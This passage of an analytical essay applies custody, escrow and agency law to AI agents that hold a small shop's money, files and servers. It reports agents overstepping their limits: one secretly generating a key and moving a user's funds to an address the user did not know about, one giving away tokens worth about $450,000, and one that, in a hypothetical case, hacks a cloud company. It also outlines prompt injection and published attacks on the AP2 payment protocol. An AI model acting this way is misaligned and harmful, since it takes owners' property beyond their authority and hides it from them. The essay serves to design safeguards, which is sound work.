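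Because of poor records, the gap persisted for years while companies argued about whose figures were right. After the collapse, the banks didn't know whom to pay, so these customers received even the money that was there late.

### Celsius and the transfer of title

Celsius Network took cryptocurrency deposits into what it called Earn accounts, paid interest on them, and lent or invested the coins. It froze withdrawals in June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy the next month. About 600,000 Earn accounts then held roughly $4.2 billion in cryptocurrency, and many of their owners assumed the coins were still theirs.

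Judge Martin Glenn of the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan ruled in January 2023 that the coins in Celsius's Earn accounts belonged to the company. By clicking to accept the terms of use, customers had granted Celsius "all right and title" to the coins, including ownership, and the right to lend, sell or pledge them. The Earn customers therefore became unsecured creditors, though Glenn left them free to pursue other claims, such as fraud or breach of contract. Celsius also offered Custody accounts, under which customers kept title, and in December 2022 Glenn had allowed some of those customers to withdraw their coins.

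Celsius had other failings, including fraud by its chief executive, but the ruling would have been the same if its managers had been honest and its books perfect. A careful record of what a company owes its customers doesn't make those customers the owners of the assets, and § 8.12 doesn't protect them because it applies "subject to any agreement with the principal".

The lamp shop's owner should therefore check the provider's terms for any transfer of title, or any right to lend, invest or pledge what the agent holds. The owner should also check who owns any prepaid balance. If the shop pays $500 into an account for its agent to spend, the money may still belong to the shop, or the shop may have bought $500 of credit from the provider. If the provider fails, the shop can ask for the money as its own property only in the first case.

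### The reconciliation rule

Reconciliation means comparing the holder's record of what it owes each owner with what it actually holds. Client-asset regimes, the rules for firms that hold other people's money and investments, rest on a simple inequality. For each asset,

H ≥ B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

where H is the quantity held and B₁ to Bₙ are the owners' balances. The firm checks this on a fixed schedule and immediately makes up any shortfall with its own money.

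The firm has to apply the rule to each asset separately, because the price of bitcoin may fall overnight and a surplus of it can't safely cover missing dollars. FTX couldn't have done this because its records merged cash and stablecoins. An overdrawn customer's balance should count as zero. Otherwise, one customer's debt would reduce the total of customers' balances and hide that the firm had spent another customer's money.

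Suppose a provider keeps digital dollars for the lamp shop, a bakery and a florist in one wallet. The shop has $400, the bakery $350 and the florist $250, and the wallet holds $1,000. On Tuesday the agent pays one of the shop's suppliers $120, but the software crashes before it records the payment.

| | Ledger with the entry missing | Corrected ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp shop | $400 | $280 |
| Bakery | $350 | $350 |
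| Florist | $250 | $250 |
| Total owed | $1,000 | $880 |
| Held in the wallet | $880 | $880 |
| Shortfall | $120 | None |

That evening the provider compares the totals, finds the shortfall, and puts in $120 of its own before it knows the cause. It then finds the payment to the supplier in the wallet's transactions, reduces the shop's balance to $280, and takes its $120 back. If the agent had instead made an unauthorized payment to a stranger, the shop's balance would stay at $400 and the provider's $120 would stay in the wallet.

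Without the check, the loss could fall on someone who had nothing to do with the payment. If the shop closed its account and withdrew $400, and the bakery then withdrew $350, the florist would find $130 in the wallet instead of $250.

The rule doesn't catch every error. If the florist deposits $50 and the provider fails to record it, the wallet has more than enough money, but the florist's balance is too low. A careful provider therefore investigates surpluses too. If the provider credits the florist's $50 to the bakery by mistake, the totals still match, and only the florist is likely to notice.

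The comparison is also useless unless the two sides come from independent sources. A provider should read a wallet's balance from the blockchain, or an account's from the bank, and never from the agent's summary. Some exchanges let customers check balances through cryptographic proofs, but these proofs too depend on a complete record of what the exchange owes.

### British and American rules in 2026

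British investment firms follow the client-assets rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They hold client money on trust, in bank accounts separate from their own. Every business day they compare the client money they should have with the amount they hold, and they must pay in any shortfall by the close of business that day. They also compare their own records with those of their banks.

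On May 7, 2026, stricter safeguarding rules took effect for companies that issue electronic money or make payments. The FCA had found that such firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 were short, on average, by 65% of the money they owed customers. These firms must now reconcile customers' funds once every business day, report to the FCA monthly and, unless they are very small, have an annual safeguarding audit. Their customers still aren't protected by a statutory trust. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held in *ipagoo* that an electronic-money company's customers instead have a priority claim on the safeguarded funds.

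In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's custody rule generally requires registered investment advisers with custody of clients' funds or securities to keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or a broker. The custodian may hold the assets in a separate account for each client, or in an account that contains only clients' assets and is in the adviser's name as agent or trustee. The adviser must also have reason to believe that the custodian sends clients statements at least every quarter, and many advisers face surprise examinations by an accountant. The rule relies more on an outside company holding the assets and keeping its own records, and doesn't require the adviser to reconcile daily.

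The SEC's definition of custody includes any arrangement that lets an adviser withdraw a client's assets by instructing the custodian. SEC staff have advised that having a client's online password can be enough if it allows withdrawals. Keeping the money in the client's bank doesn't exempt an adviser that gives an AI agent such a password from the custody rule. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal to extend the rule to nearly all client assets, though it later listed new amendments on its agenda.

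Few providers of general AI agents are investment firms, payment companies or registered advisers, so most of these rules don't bind them. None of the rules covers assets such as a folder of invoices or a cloud server. But a provider that takes customers' money into its own accounts may well need a license, and Britain plans to regulate companies that safeguard cryptocurrency from October 2027. Other providers can use the rules as a tested model for their contracts.

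### Pooled wallets and shared accounts

A platform that funds all its users' agent wallets from a single treasury has the same weakness as Synapse if its ledger is the only record of who owns what. The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate address, since new blockchain addresses cost little or nothing to create. Anyone can then see how much each address holds, and a missing entry for one customer doesn't affect another's balance. Separate addresses do not prevent theft if the same key or employee controls them all.

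A provider may still have good reasons to pool customers' assets, such as lower network fees. It should then ask for customers' agreement, keep its own money elsewhere, and reconcile after every transaction or at least every hour. A daily check suits a firm whose staff make payments during office hours, but an agent can make hundreds of wrong payments before that check. If the provider pays its own network fees from the pool, it is spending customers' money, even if each amount is small.

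Providers can also mix assets that aren't money. Suppose a provider rents servers for 50 shops through one account with a cloud host, so the host sees only one customer. If one shop's agent runs up a large bill or breaks the host's rules, the host may suspend the account and take all 50 websites offline. If the provider stops paying or goes bankrupt, a shop can't easily persuade the host that one of the servers is its own. The account makes the shops' property appear to be the provider's, which the opening words of § 8.12 forbid.

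California's rule for human agents suggests that each shop should have an account in its own name and give the agent a scoped token for it. Where the host offers only one account, the provider can use a separate sub-account labeled with each shop's name and record which servers belong to which shop. A shared login also makes it harder to determine which user's instructions led to a deletion.

### Memory shared between clients

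Many agents store notes for later sessions. Suppose the lamp shop's agent notes that a supplier has agreed to a 15% discount, and the provider keeps this note in a memory that a rival shop's agent also uses. The next day the rival's agent asks the supplier for the same terms. Reconciliation can't detect this kind of mixing, because the lamp shop still has its note and its discount, so there is no shortfall to find. The provider has to prevent it by giving each client a separate store that other clients' agents can't search.

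A human agent who did the same without consent would breach the duty of confidentiality. The problem is worse if one provider's agent represents both the shop and the supplier. The supplier could learn the shop's highest acceptable price through a shared memory without anybody deciding to disclose it. According to the American Law Institute, an agent acting for both sides of a deal must tell each about the other and deal fairly with both.

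Providers can easily test whether one client's data leaks into work for another. They can put an invented supplier with an unusual name in one client's memory, run typical tasks for other clients, and search the output for that name. Any match proves that the clients' memory stores aren't separate, but the test can miss leaks.

Researchers have started to test related duties. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, translates the duties of loyalty, obedience to authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence into events that software can check in a log. An agent that leaks its user's price limit fails on confidentiality even if it reaches a good deal. The benchmark does not include a duty to keep property separate, but one would be fairly easy to add. A tester could give an agent two users' wallets and count how often it pays one user's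 bill with the other's money.

### Addresses an agent creates for itself

An agent can also separate an asset from its owner. Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026) describes a test in which a user told an agent to buy $2 of tokens on Polymarket, a prediction market that required a particular kind of digital signature. The user's wallet split control of its key among several parties and could have produced that signature, but the agent's software assumed that a signer must have the whole key, so the agent concluded that the wallet couldn't sign.

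Instead of stopping, the agent generated a new private key, created a temporary address, moved the user's $2 there, and bought the tokens. This completed the task, but the tokens were at an address the user didn't know about, and the user's balance showed zero. The user learned what had happened only by asking where the money was.

Cobo sells wallets, so it has an interest in publicizing the danger, and a single $2 purchase doesn't show how often agents do this. But the mechanism is plausible. A key that exists only in an agent's working memory may vanish when the session ends, and nobody could then move the tokens again. An ordinary reconciliation would show that $2 had left the wallet, but the provider would have to trace the payment to discover that the user still had something of value elsewhere.

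Cobo recommends a set of rules outside the agent that can forbid it to generate keys, and a monitor that alerts the user when assets move to a new address. Banning key generation seems right for most users, since few tasks need a new address. When a task does need one, the wallet company should create the address under the user's control, and the provider should add it to the ledger before any money moves.

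### Records made as the agent works

The $120 in the example went missing because the system paid first and wrote the entry afterward, which is a common flaw. A safer system records the payment as pending, reserves the amount from the shop's balance, and only then sends the money. It marks the entry complete once the wallet confirms the transfer. If the software crashes in between, the pending entry remains, so the provider knows which payment to check. The restarted agent can also see that it may already have paid, so it is less likely to pay the supplier twice.

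Ordinary software should write the transaction records, because a language model may forget an entry, invent one or get a figure wrong. The model can propose a payment and give the reason for it, but the payment system should supply the amount, time, recipient, transaction number and the name of the user whose money it was.

A provider needs this ledger even if it keeps an execution trace. The trace can show that the agent sent $120 at 3:14 p.m., but it may not show whether the money belonged to the lamp shop, the bakery or the florist. Desai and Riedl list keeping the principal's property separate and accounted for among a human agent's duties, and a provider needs both records to do the same. Each tool call that moves an asset should carry the number of its ledger entry, so that anyone who finds a gap in one record can look for the cause in the other.

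## Releasing assets only on valid instructions

A complete ledger can still record a payment that the agent should not have made. Suppose the lamp shop orders 200 lampshades for $900 and tells its agent to pay when they arrive. The supplier then emails asking for early payment, a second email gives new bank details, and the owner's business partner writes to cancel the order. The agent must determine which of these messages it has to obey. Escrow holders have long faced the same problem, and courts have given them fairly exact rules.

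### How escrow works

The California Department of Real Estate's guide *Escrow* describes the usual steps in a house sale through escrow. The buyer and seller first need a binding agreement. The seller then deposits a signed deed, and the buyer deposits money. Both sign written instructions listing what must happen before the escrow holder releases anything.

The holder then orders a report on claims against the property, looks for anything the instructions don't cover, and asks existing lenders what the seller still owes them. It waits for checks to clear, which can take up to ten days. Before closing, it audits the file and accounts for every item. Then it sends the deed for recording, pays out the money, and gives each side a closing statement.

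The holder has no discretion here. Once both sides have signed joint instructions, neither can change them alone, and the holder can't accept performance after the deadline. The instructions therefore have to be clear, and the department tells holders to avoid vague terms.

For the lampshades, a workable condition would be that the carrier's records show delivery to the shop's address, because ordinary software can check that. Delivery of the wrong goods would also meet this condition, so the shop might add a day for the owner to inspect the contents. "Pay when the goods are satisfactory" would require the holder to judge quality, which is not an escrow holder's job.

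### Whose instructions count

The Supreme Court of California set out an escrow holder's duties in *Summit Financial Holdings v. Continental Lawyers Title Co.* (2002). John Furnish had taken a $425,000 loan, secured on a property, from a company called Talbert. Talbert assigned its rights in the loan to another company, Summit. The assignment was publicly recorded, but neither company notified Furnish. In 1995 Furnish refinanced, and Continental, which held the new lender's money in escrow, was instructed to pay off Talbert. Continental's title report listed the assignment, but Continental followed its instructions and paid Talbert. Talbert never passed the money on, and Summit sued Continental.

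Summit lost because it was not a party to the escrow, so Continental owed it no duty of care. Justice Brown, writing for the court, started from the rule that an escrow holder "must comply strictly with the instructions of the parties". The holder is a fiduciary only in carrying out those instructions. It has no general duty to police its customers' affairs, and unless it has clear evidence of fraud, it need only follow the instructions.

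An earlier California case, *Kirby*, had treated notice of an assignment as a new instruction, but Brown rejected this. A party to the escrow can redirect its own money by assigning it to someone else, but strangers can't change the parties' instructions by making a deal between themselves. By this test, the supplier's request for early payment doesn't bind the lamp shop's agent. The agent might pass the request on to the owner but should not pay.

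Justice Werdegar agreed with the result but warned that a borrower who had to repay a loan twice because the escrow holder paid the wrong lender might still recover from the holder, even if the holder had followed its instructions. The holder or the new lender typically writes those instructions, not the borrower. AI agents raise the same concern because an agent often turns its user's casual request into the formal instruction that other companies follow.

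In *Rianda v. San Benito Title Guar. Co.* (1950), Chief Justice Gibson wrote that an escrow holder must obey instructions and also use reasonable skill and ordinary diligence. A title company had received a buyer's $5,000 check without explanation and put it in a file. Seven weeks later, the buyer emptied the account it was drawn on. The court upheld a finding that the company had not been negligent, because nobody had told it to cash the check.

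### When instructions conflict

The business partner's cancellation is harder to handle than the supplier's request, because the partner may have as much right to instruct the agent as the owner does. *Virtanen v. O'Connell* (2006) shows what an escrow holder should not do when one party cancels. Jorma Virtanen agreed to sell 1.4 million shares for $1.75 million and left the certificates with the buyers' lawyer, Christopher O'Connell, who was to hold them until three conditions were met. Virtanen then canceled the sale and asked for the certificates back. O'Connell closed the deal anyway and sent the certificates for transfer, which led to a $1,985,000 judgment against him and his firm.

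Justice Moore, for the California Court of Appeal, explained that a holder facing competing demands can keep the property or start an interpleader action, which brings all the claimants before a court. The court first decides whether the holder may use the procedure. If so, the holder deposits the property with the court, which can release the holder from further liability while the claimants argue about who gets what.

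O'Connell argued that closing the deal had much the same effect, since Virtanen was bound to sue. Moore disagreed, because once the shares have left escrow, an innocent buyer may acquire them before the owner can get to court. Interpleader used to be harder to obtain. Under the older rules, listed by the California Supreme Court in *Hancock Oil Co. v. Hopkins*, a holder could not use it after taking on a separate liability to one of the claimants. California loosened these rules by statute in 1881.

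A $900 dispute over lampshades is too small to take to court, but the agent can still do the first half of what Moore describes by keeping the money where it is and telling both partners that they disagree. The provider can prevent most such disputes by asking, when the shop signs up, whose instruction prevails or whether large payments need both partners. O'Connell's case also suggests that the payment software should check for a cancellation immediately before it pays.

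### Handing the asset to the wrong person

A bailee that loses goods is usually not liable if it took reasonable care. Under the traditional rule, however, it is liable for misdelivery (handing the goods to someone who isn't entitled to them) even if it took reasonable care.

In the High Court of Australia's *Tozer Kemsley & Millbourn v. Collier's Interstate Transport Service* (1956), a warehouse near Melbourne was storing galvanized iron. The owner wrote that the warehouse could release it to "the carrier of Mr. Duncan". A man who signed as A. L. Cann arrived in an unfamiliar truck with a penciled note, signed "Dawson", asking for 140 bundles. The warehouse gave him 131, worth £2,096, and the owner never got them back.

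All five judges held the warehouse liable, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Dixon and two others reasoned that a bailee that departs from the agreed terms of delivery must prove that the owner authorized the departure. Justices Williams and Webb relied partly on this but also found that the warehouse had not taken due care to check Cann's authority. The contract excluded liability for many kinds of loss, including damage by moths and rats and losses from the warehouse's own negligence, but the court held that the clause did not cover misdelivery. A provider's terms that disclaim liability for "lost" data may likewise not protect it when its agent sends the data to a stranger, although a general cap on damages might.

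A more recent English case is closer to software because it involved PIN codes. The mining company Glencore sent 70 consignments of cobalt to Antwerp with the shipping line MSC. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trends in shipping case law*, MSC released containers there using PIN codes, which a driver entered at the terminal. The system worked for about 18 months, but in June 2012 Glencore's driver arrived to find that someone else had used the codes and taken two of the last three containers. The legal database i-law attributes the theft to a hacked computer, but according to the summary of the first judgment, *Glencore International AG v MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company SA* (2015), the evidence did not show exactly what happened.

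MSC argued that supplying the codes counted as delivering the cobalt. BLG's *Delivery of a PIN Code is Not Proper Delivery of the Goods* (2017) explains that the Court of Appeal disagreed, and MSC had to pay. The terminal had accepted a valid code, just as a bank accepts a valid token from an agent that someone has tricked.

Prompt injection is the usual way to fool an agent. An attacker plants text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Summit*'s terms, the attacker is a stranger trying to amend the instructions. If the second email about the lampshades came from a thief and the agent sends $900 to the new account, the loss looks more like misdelivery than burglary, because the agent handed the money over. Copying the agent's token from the provider's server would be closer to burglary.

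There are good reasons to hold the provider strictly liable here, since it designs the process for releasing money and the shop can't inspect or change that process. Liability would also encourage precautions such as paying only accounts that the owner has approved. But a purchasing agent has a harder job than the Melbourne warehouse, which only had to recognize one customer's carrier. The agent has to read strangers' messages all day and pay people it has never dealt with, perhaps for a fee of $20 a month. Its owner may also have switched off the approval step. A provider that had to insure every user against every deception would charge more or offer less.

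Dixon's reasoning suggests a compromise. If a payment's recipient or amount falls outside what the owner approved, the provider should have to show that the owner authorized it, and having taken care should not be a defense. If the payment falls within the approved terms and the deception concerned something else, such as the quality of the goods, reasonable care should be enough. The first rule would cover the changed bank details. Whether the owner's bank must also refund the payment, under Regulation E or otherwise, is a separate question.

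### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

An agent can also give assets away when no one has planted an instruction. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens with a paper value of around $450,000. Its developer, Nik Pash, explained how this happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent on OpenClaw as a personal project. He gave it an account on X, access to trading tools and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to do whatever it wanted. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it, with a rude remark, to people on X who begged for money.

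Then the agent stopped responding. It had produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's supplier allowed, and the supplier rejected every further request containing that conversation. When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk, then summarizes the conversation to shorten it. Neither step happened, because the session crashed before it reached the length that triggers them, and summarizing needed a working call to the model. Pash had to start a new session, which discarded the old conversation, and told the agent to catch up by reading its past messages.

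These restored the agent's habit of giving tokens away, but not its knowledge that it already owned 5% of the supply, which it had never written down. A man on X then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterward. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed they had all come from the new purchase, and sent him all of them.

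The reported values differ because the token had few buyers. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the tokens at about $441,000 at the time, and Pash rounds to $450,000. Both figures are the number of tokens times the latest price, a little over 0.8 cents each. But the recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, less than a tenth of a cent each. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, points out that large sales in thin markets push the price down, so price times quantity is a poor estimate of what a holding would sell for.

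The price also moved quickly. The agent posted that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars, and *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin* (Sikder, 2026) also gives roughly $250,000. SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000. The $40,000 is the best evidence of what they would have sold for that day, though selling them more slowly might have brought in more.

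HodlFM (2026) reports a different explanation from an X user called Branch. Blockchains store amounts as whole numbers, and software has to add the decimal point. Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misplaced the point by three digits. That error would produce the amount sent, but it would match the agent's entire holding only by coincidence. Pash's account explains the match, and he could read the agent's records. Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found nothing to confirm it.

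Under either explanation, a wallet rule blocking gifts above $500 would have stopped the transfer. Pash had set no such limit, so it is hard to say that the agent broke an instruction. The intended $300 existed only in the agent's own plan, and no other software checked the payment against it.

### What payment protocols record

Several companies are trying to put the owner's instructions into a form that other software can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed records called mandates. Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants 200 lampshades for at most $900 and then goes home. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

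1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. The owner reads them on a screen that no language model controls and approves them for signing. The mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent fills a cart at the supplier's website, and the supplier signs the cart with its prices.
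3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the supplier's signed cart, so they don't work for any other cart.
4. The supplier checks the purchase against the owner's limits, and the company that provides the card details checks the payment. Ordinary code has to do this, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.
5. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.

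An owner who stays to watch approves the final cart directly, and the open mandates aren't needed.

If a dispute follows, these records can show which limits somebody signed, which cart the agent accepted and what the supplier charged, but they are weaker evidence of what the owner wanted. In some versions the agent's provider, rather than the owner, holds the key that signs the owner's approval, so the signature is only as reliable as the provider. The agent also drafts the mandate. If it turns "200 lampshades for the spring range" into "200 lampshades, any color" and the tired owner approves the change, every later check will accept lampshades in the wrong color.

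An attacker can exploit this gap without forging anything. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high in at least one configuration, and built working attacks for all eight. The attacker generally manipulates product listings, tool results or messages from other agents, which AP2 does not sign, so that the agent produces a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own to test. Their attacks show what is possible, but not how often it happens. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested an earlier version of AP2, had identified the same gap between correct signatures and trustworthy information.

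Related systems have similar limits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) observes that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent provides after-the-fact proof of what the user authorized, which helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent them. ZTRV ties each mandate to its circumstances with a single-use number, which adds about 3.8 milliseconds, but its designers leave planted instructions as an open problem.

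Other protocols record less about the owner. With x402, as Mao and colleagues describe it, a web server responds to the agent's request by requiring payment, and the agent pays and resends the request. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, adds a receipt and can hold money in escrow while the agent runs up small charges. Either can show that the agent paid the amount the server charged, but that does little to help an owner who never wanted the service. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, is closer to true escrow. Like the Agent Commerce Protocol, on which it builds, it relies on an evaluator to decide whether to release the money. Its designers pointed to more than $3 million in payments between agents made without escrow or verification.

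Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the provider has the instruction, and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The agent may have used a permission to shop that the user granted weeks earlier for something else.

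Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into a short rule, such as "no purchase", and store it with the user's original words. The user would approve the rule, every request would include a reference number, and the retailer would check the rule before selling. AP2 already does some of this, but it does not specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require evidence linking one company's records to another's.

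### Following the words or serving the purpose

Under AP2, the supplier and the card company act rather like escrow holders, since they only check a purchase against written limits. The shop's own agent is in a different position. Its duties could be modeled on those of an escrow holder, who follows the words of the instructions, or those of a legal agent, who must also consider what the principal was trying to achieve.

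In *Lee v. Title Ins. & Trust Co.* (1968), the buyers of a property complained that the escrow holder had known others were defrauding them and had kept quiet. The California Court of Appeal held that the holder had no duty to go beyond its instructions and report suspicious facts, because a holder with that duty could be sued by one side for staying silent or by both for repeating something false. An escrow holder also serves parties whose interests conflict, so it can't pursue either one's goals. Under the real estate department's somewhat stricter guide, holders should pass on material facts they learn in the course of the job.

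The lamp shop's agent serves only the shop, so most of this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Suppose the owner has told it to reorder a certain lampshade every month, and the maker recalls that model because it overheats. An escrow holder with the same instruction could pay for another batch, but a good legal agent would stop and tell the owner, who obviously doesn't want unsafe lampshades.

When somebody else wants the money, the escrow holder's approach of paying only when a set condition is met works better than trying to work out what the owner would want. A supplier who asks for early payment may have a moving story about a sick child or a failing bank, and could use it to argue that the owner would agree. An agent that pays only on proof of delivery has no reason to consider that argument, and is also harder for a thief to persuade.

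The shop can have both if the agent uses the owner's purpose only as a reason to hold back. The agent may delay a payment that the instruction's wording allows if the payment seems to defeat the instruction's purpose. It may not make a payment that the wording forbids, even if it thinks the owner would approve. The shop will sometimes miss a purchase as a result. If the perfect lampshades turn up at $950 and the limit is $900, the agent has to ask, and another buyer may get them first. But asking is safer because the owner can raise a limit in seconds and may never recover a payment.

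### When an instruction is unclear

It is often unclear whether an instruction is valid. The owner might write "pay Harlan" when Harlan, a supplier, has sent two invoices, or "clear out last year's customers". The agent should then leave the asset where it is, ask the owner, and if something has to happen in the meantime, choose a step that the owner can undo.

The agent should ask a specific question, because "Harlan has sent invoices for $450 and $540. Should I pay one or both?" is much easier to answer than a request for clarification. It should send the question through a channel it already knows belongs to the owner, never by replying to the message that caused the doubt. While it waits for an answer about the customer records, it can move last year's files to an archive folder without deleting anything.

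Waiting also carries risks. The title company in *Rianda* kept a check in its files until the buyer's account could no longer cover it, and an unpaid bill can take a website offline. If the shop has told its agent to keep the website running and the domain name expires at midnight, the agent can renew it for one year at the usual price without asking first, but it should not buy ten years to get a discount.

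If the owner doesn't reply, the agent should keep holding the assets. In a hypothetical case from the Singapore working group, Alice's agent hacked a cloud company while she was asleep to get her into a popular class before it filled up. If the agent had waited for her answer, she might have missed the class.

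## Telling the owner what is held and what went wrong

Asking the owner a question helps only if the owner knows enough to answer it. The lamp shop's owner may have forgotten that the agent can still read the customer list, and may not know that the provider earns a commission from one of the suppliers. Agency law requires a legal agent to volunteer facts like these.

### The duty to inform

Under § 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as Cheong and colleagues summarize it, a legal agent must pass on a fact if it knows, or has good reason to think, that the principal would want to hear it. An Ohio court had already called full disclosure "fundamental to the fiduciary relation of principal and agent" in *Mecklenborg v. Niehaus* (1948). The court quoted the first Restatement, which required only "reasonable efforts" and exempted information that the agent could not pass on without violating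 a superior duty to someone else. That exemption matters to a provider with many customers. After a leak, it should tell the lamp shop which of the shop's files got out, but not what the bakery lost.

How much information an agent must volunteer depends on what it has taken on. In *Dennis Langwith And Ben Langwith, Individuals v. American National General Insurance Company* (2010), an Iowa couple had a $3 million umbrella policy, which pays claims above the limits of ordinary policies. When their son lost his driver's license, they agreed to exclude his driving from the policy. He later got the license back, and their insurance agent arranged a separate $250,000 policy for him. The parents assumed that the umbrella policy covered him again, but the exclusion was still in force when he crashed and a passenger was severely injured.

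The trial court ruled that the agent only had to obtain the insurance her clients requested. Chief Justice Ternus, writing for the Iowa Supreme Court, revived the claim that she should have told them about the exclusion. What she had undertaken to do depended on all the circumstances, including their conversations, their past dealings and how much the clients knew. Iowa's legislature restored a narrower rule for insurance agents in 2011, but the court had based its reasoning on general agency law. Suppose the lamp shop's owner replaces an expired card and assumes that the old list of approved suppliers still applies, but the provider's software has cleared the list. If the provider advertised a bookkeeper that would watch the shop's spending, it could hardly argue that it had no duty to tell the owner.

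Silence can also expose the owner to claims from others, because the law often treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. DeMott describes this rule, called imputation, as central to how agency law makes one person responsible for another's actions. If the provider is the shop's legal agent and doesn't pass on a recall notice for lampshades that overheat, a customer whose house burns down could argue that the shop knew about the defect. An escrow holder has a narrower duty to disclose.

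### When consent excuses a conflict of interest

A legal agent may have a conflict of interest if the principal consents under the conditions in § 8.06. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose all material facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It may leave out facts that the principal has indicated they already know or don't want to know. Blanket consent to every conflict is not enough.

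Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, then chooses the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase would pass a check against the user's limit. But the user agreed to the limit without knowing about the deal or the cheaper offer, so that agreement doesn't excuse the conflict of interest. Labeling the seller a "partner" would not be adequate disclosure either, since it leaves out the $25 difference.

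A provider whose agents represent both the lamp shop and its supplier may need consent from both. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Hiroshi Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Company* (2016) that a real estate broker may act for both the buyer and the seller if both agree after full disclosure.

### What the owner needs to know

The owner needs a list of what the agent holds and what it can do with each item. The list should show what each service actually lets the agent do, which may be more than the owner intended. PocketOS created a token to manage web domains without realizing that the token could also delete storage. An entry reading "can delete storage" would have given the company a chance to replace the token.

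Owners also need to know who else can reach their assets. The model developer may receive the text of every email the agent reads, a hosting company may store the tokens, and each outside tool receives whatever the agent sends it. Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent needs authority from the principal, whether actual or apparent, before it can bring in a subagent. A list of these companies therefore gives the owner a chance to object.

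The provider's own interests are harder for an owner to discover. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing that could influence an agent's decisions. They find no requirement or standard method for disclosing such conflicts. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements, companies should disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, but it is unclear how regulators will apply the guidelines to agents that act alone. Amazon's shopping agent, for example, does not tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. A provider should also disclose whether it uses the shop's records to train models or earns interest on the shop's prepaid money.

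The provider should report losses and mistakes promptly, without waiting to be asked, because owners can't ask about something they haven't noticed. In Cobo's test, the user learned about the new address only after asking. Delay can also make a loss permanent, since a bank may be able to stop a mistaken payment today but not next week. A useful notice covers what happened, which assets it affected, what the provider has done, what the owner should do now, and what nobody knows yet.

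Providers should also report mistakes they have already repaired. If the agent pays an invoice twice and the supplier returns the money, the shop has lost nothing, but its owner may want to lower the card's limit.

### A custody statement for the lamp shop

A provider could put all this on one page and send it every month. For the lamp shop, the statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
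| Owner | The lamp shop. Only the owner can change instructions, through the provider's app. |
| Holder | The provider's full legal name, with a telephone number for reporting losses. |
| Date | Position at 9 a.m. on December 1, 2026. |
| Email account | Scoped token, expires December 31. Can read and send mail. Cannot delete mail or change settings. |
| Payment card | Limit of $1,000 a month. Spent $640 in November, after refunds. |
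| Records folder | 1,214 files. Can read and add files. Cannot delete them or share them outside the shop. |
| Cloud server | Can restart the website. Cannot delete disks, add users or rent machines. |
| Digital dollars | $280, at an address used only for this shop. The provider has the key. The shop keeps title, and the provider may not lend or pledge the money. |
| Others with access | The model developer receives the text of emails and files the agent reads, and deletes it after 30 days. A hosting company stores the tokens. |
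| Provider's interests | 4% commission from Harlan, a supplier. Earned $18 on the shop's $450 order in November. |
| Losses and mistakes | On November 12 the agent paid a carrier's $90 invoice twice. The provider told the owner that day, and the carrier refunded $90 on November 14. |
| Waiting for the owner | Last year's customer files are in an archive folder. Delete or keep? |
| Sources | Records of the card issuer, email company, storage company and cloud host, and the public blockchain, all read on December 1. |

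Ordinary software can fill in most of these entries from the outside services' records. The provider's staff have to supply the entries on commissions and outside companies, because that information is in contracts the model may never have seen. If there is nothing to report under "Losses and mistakes", the entry should read "none found" and give the date and method of the last check, because a blank entry could also mean that nobody checked.

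The entry about Harlan does not by itself satisfy § 8.06, because the owner has to consent before the agent places the November order and the statement arrives after it. When the provider first proposes Harlan as a supplier, it should disclose the commission and any cheaper offers the agent has found. It should use the monthly statement as a reminder.

### Tests of sponsored recommendations

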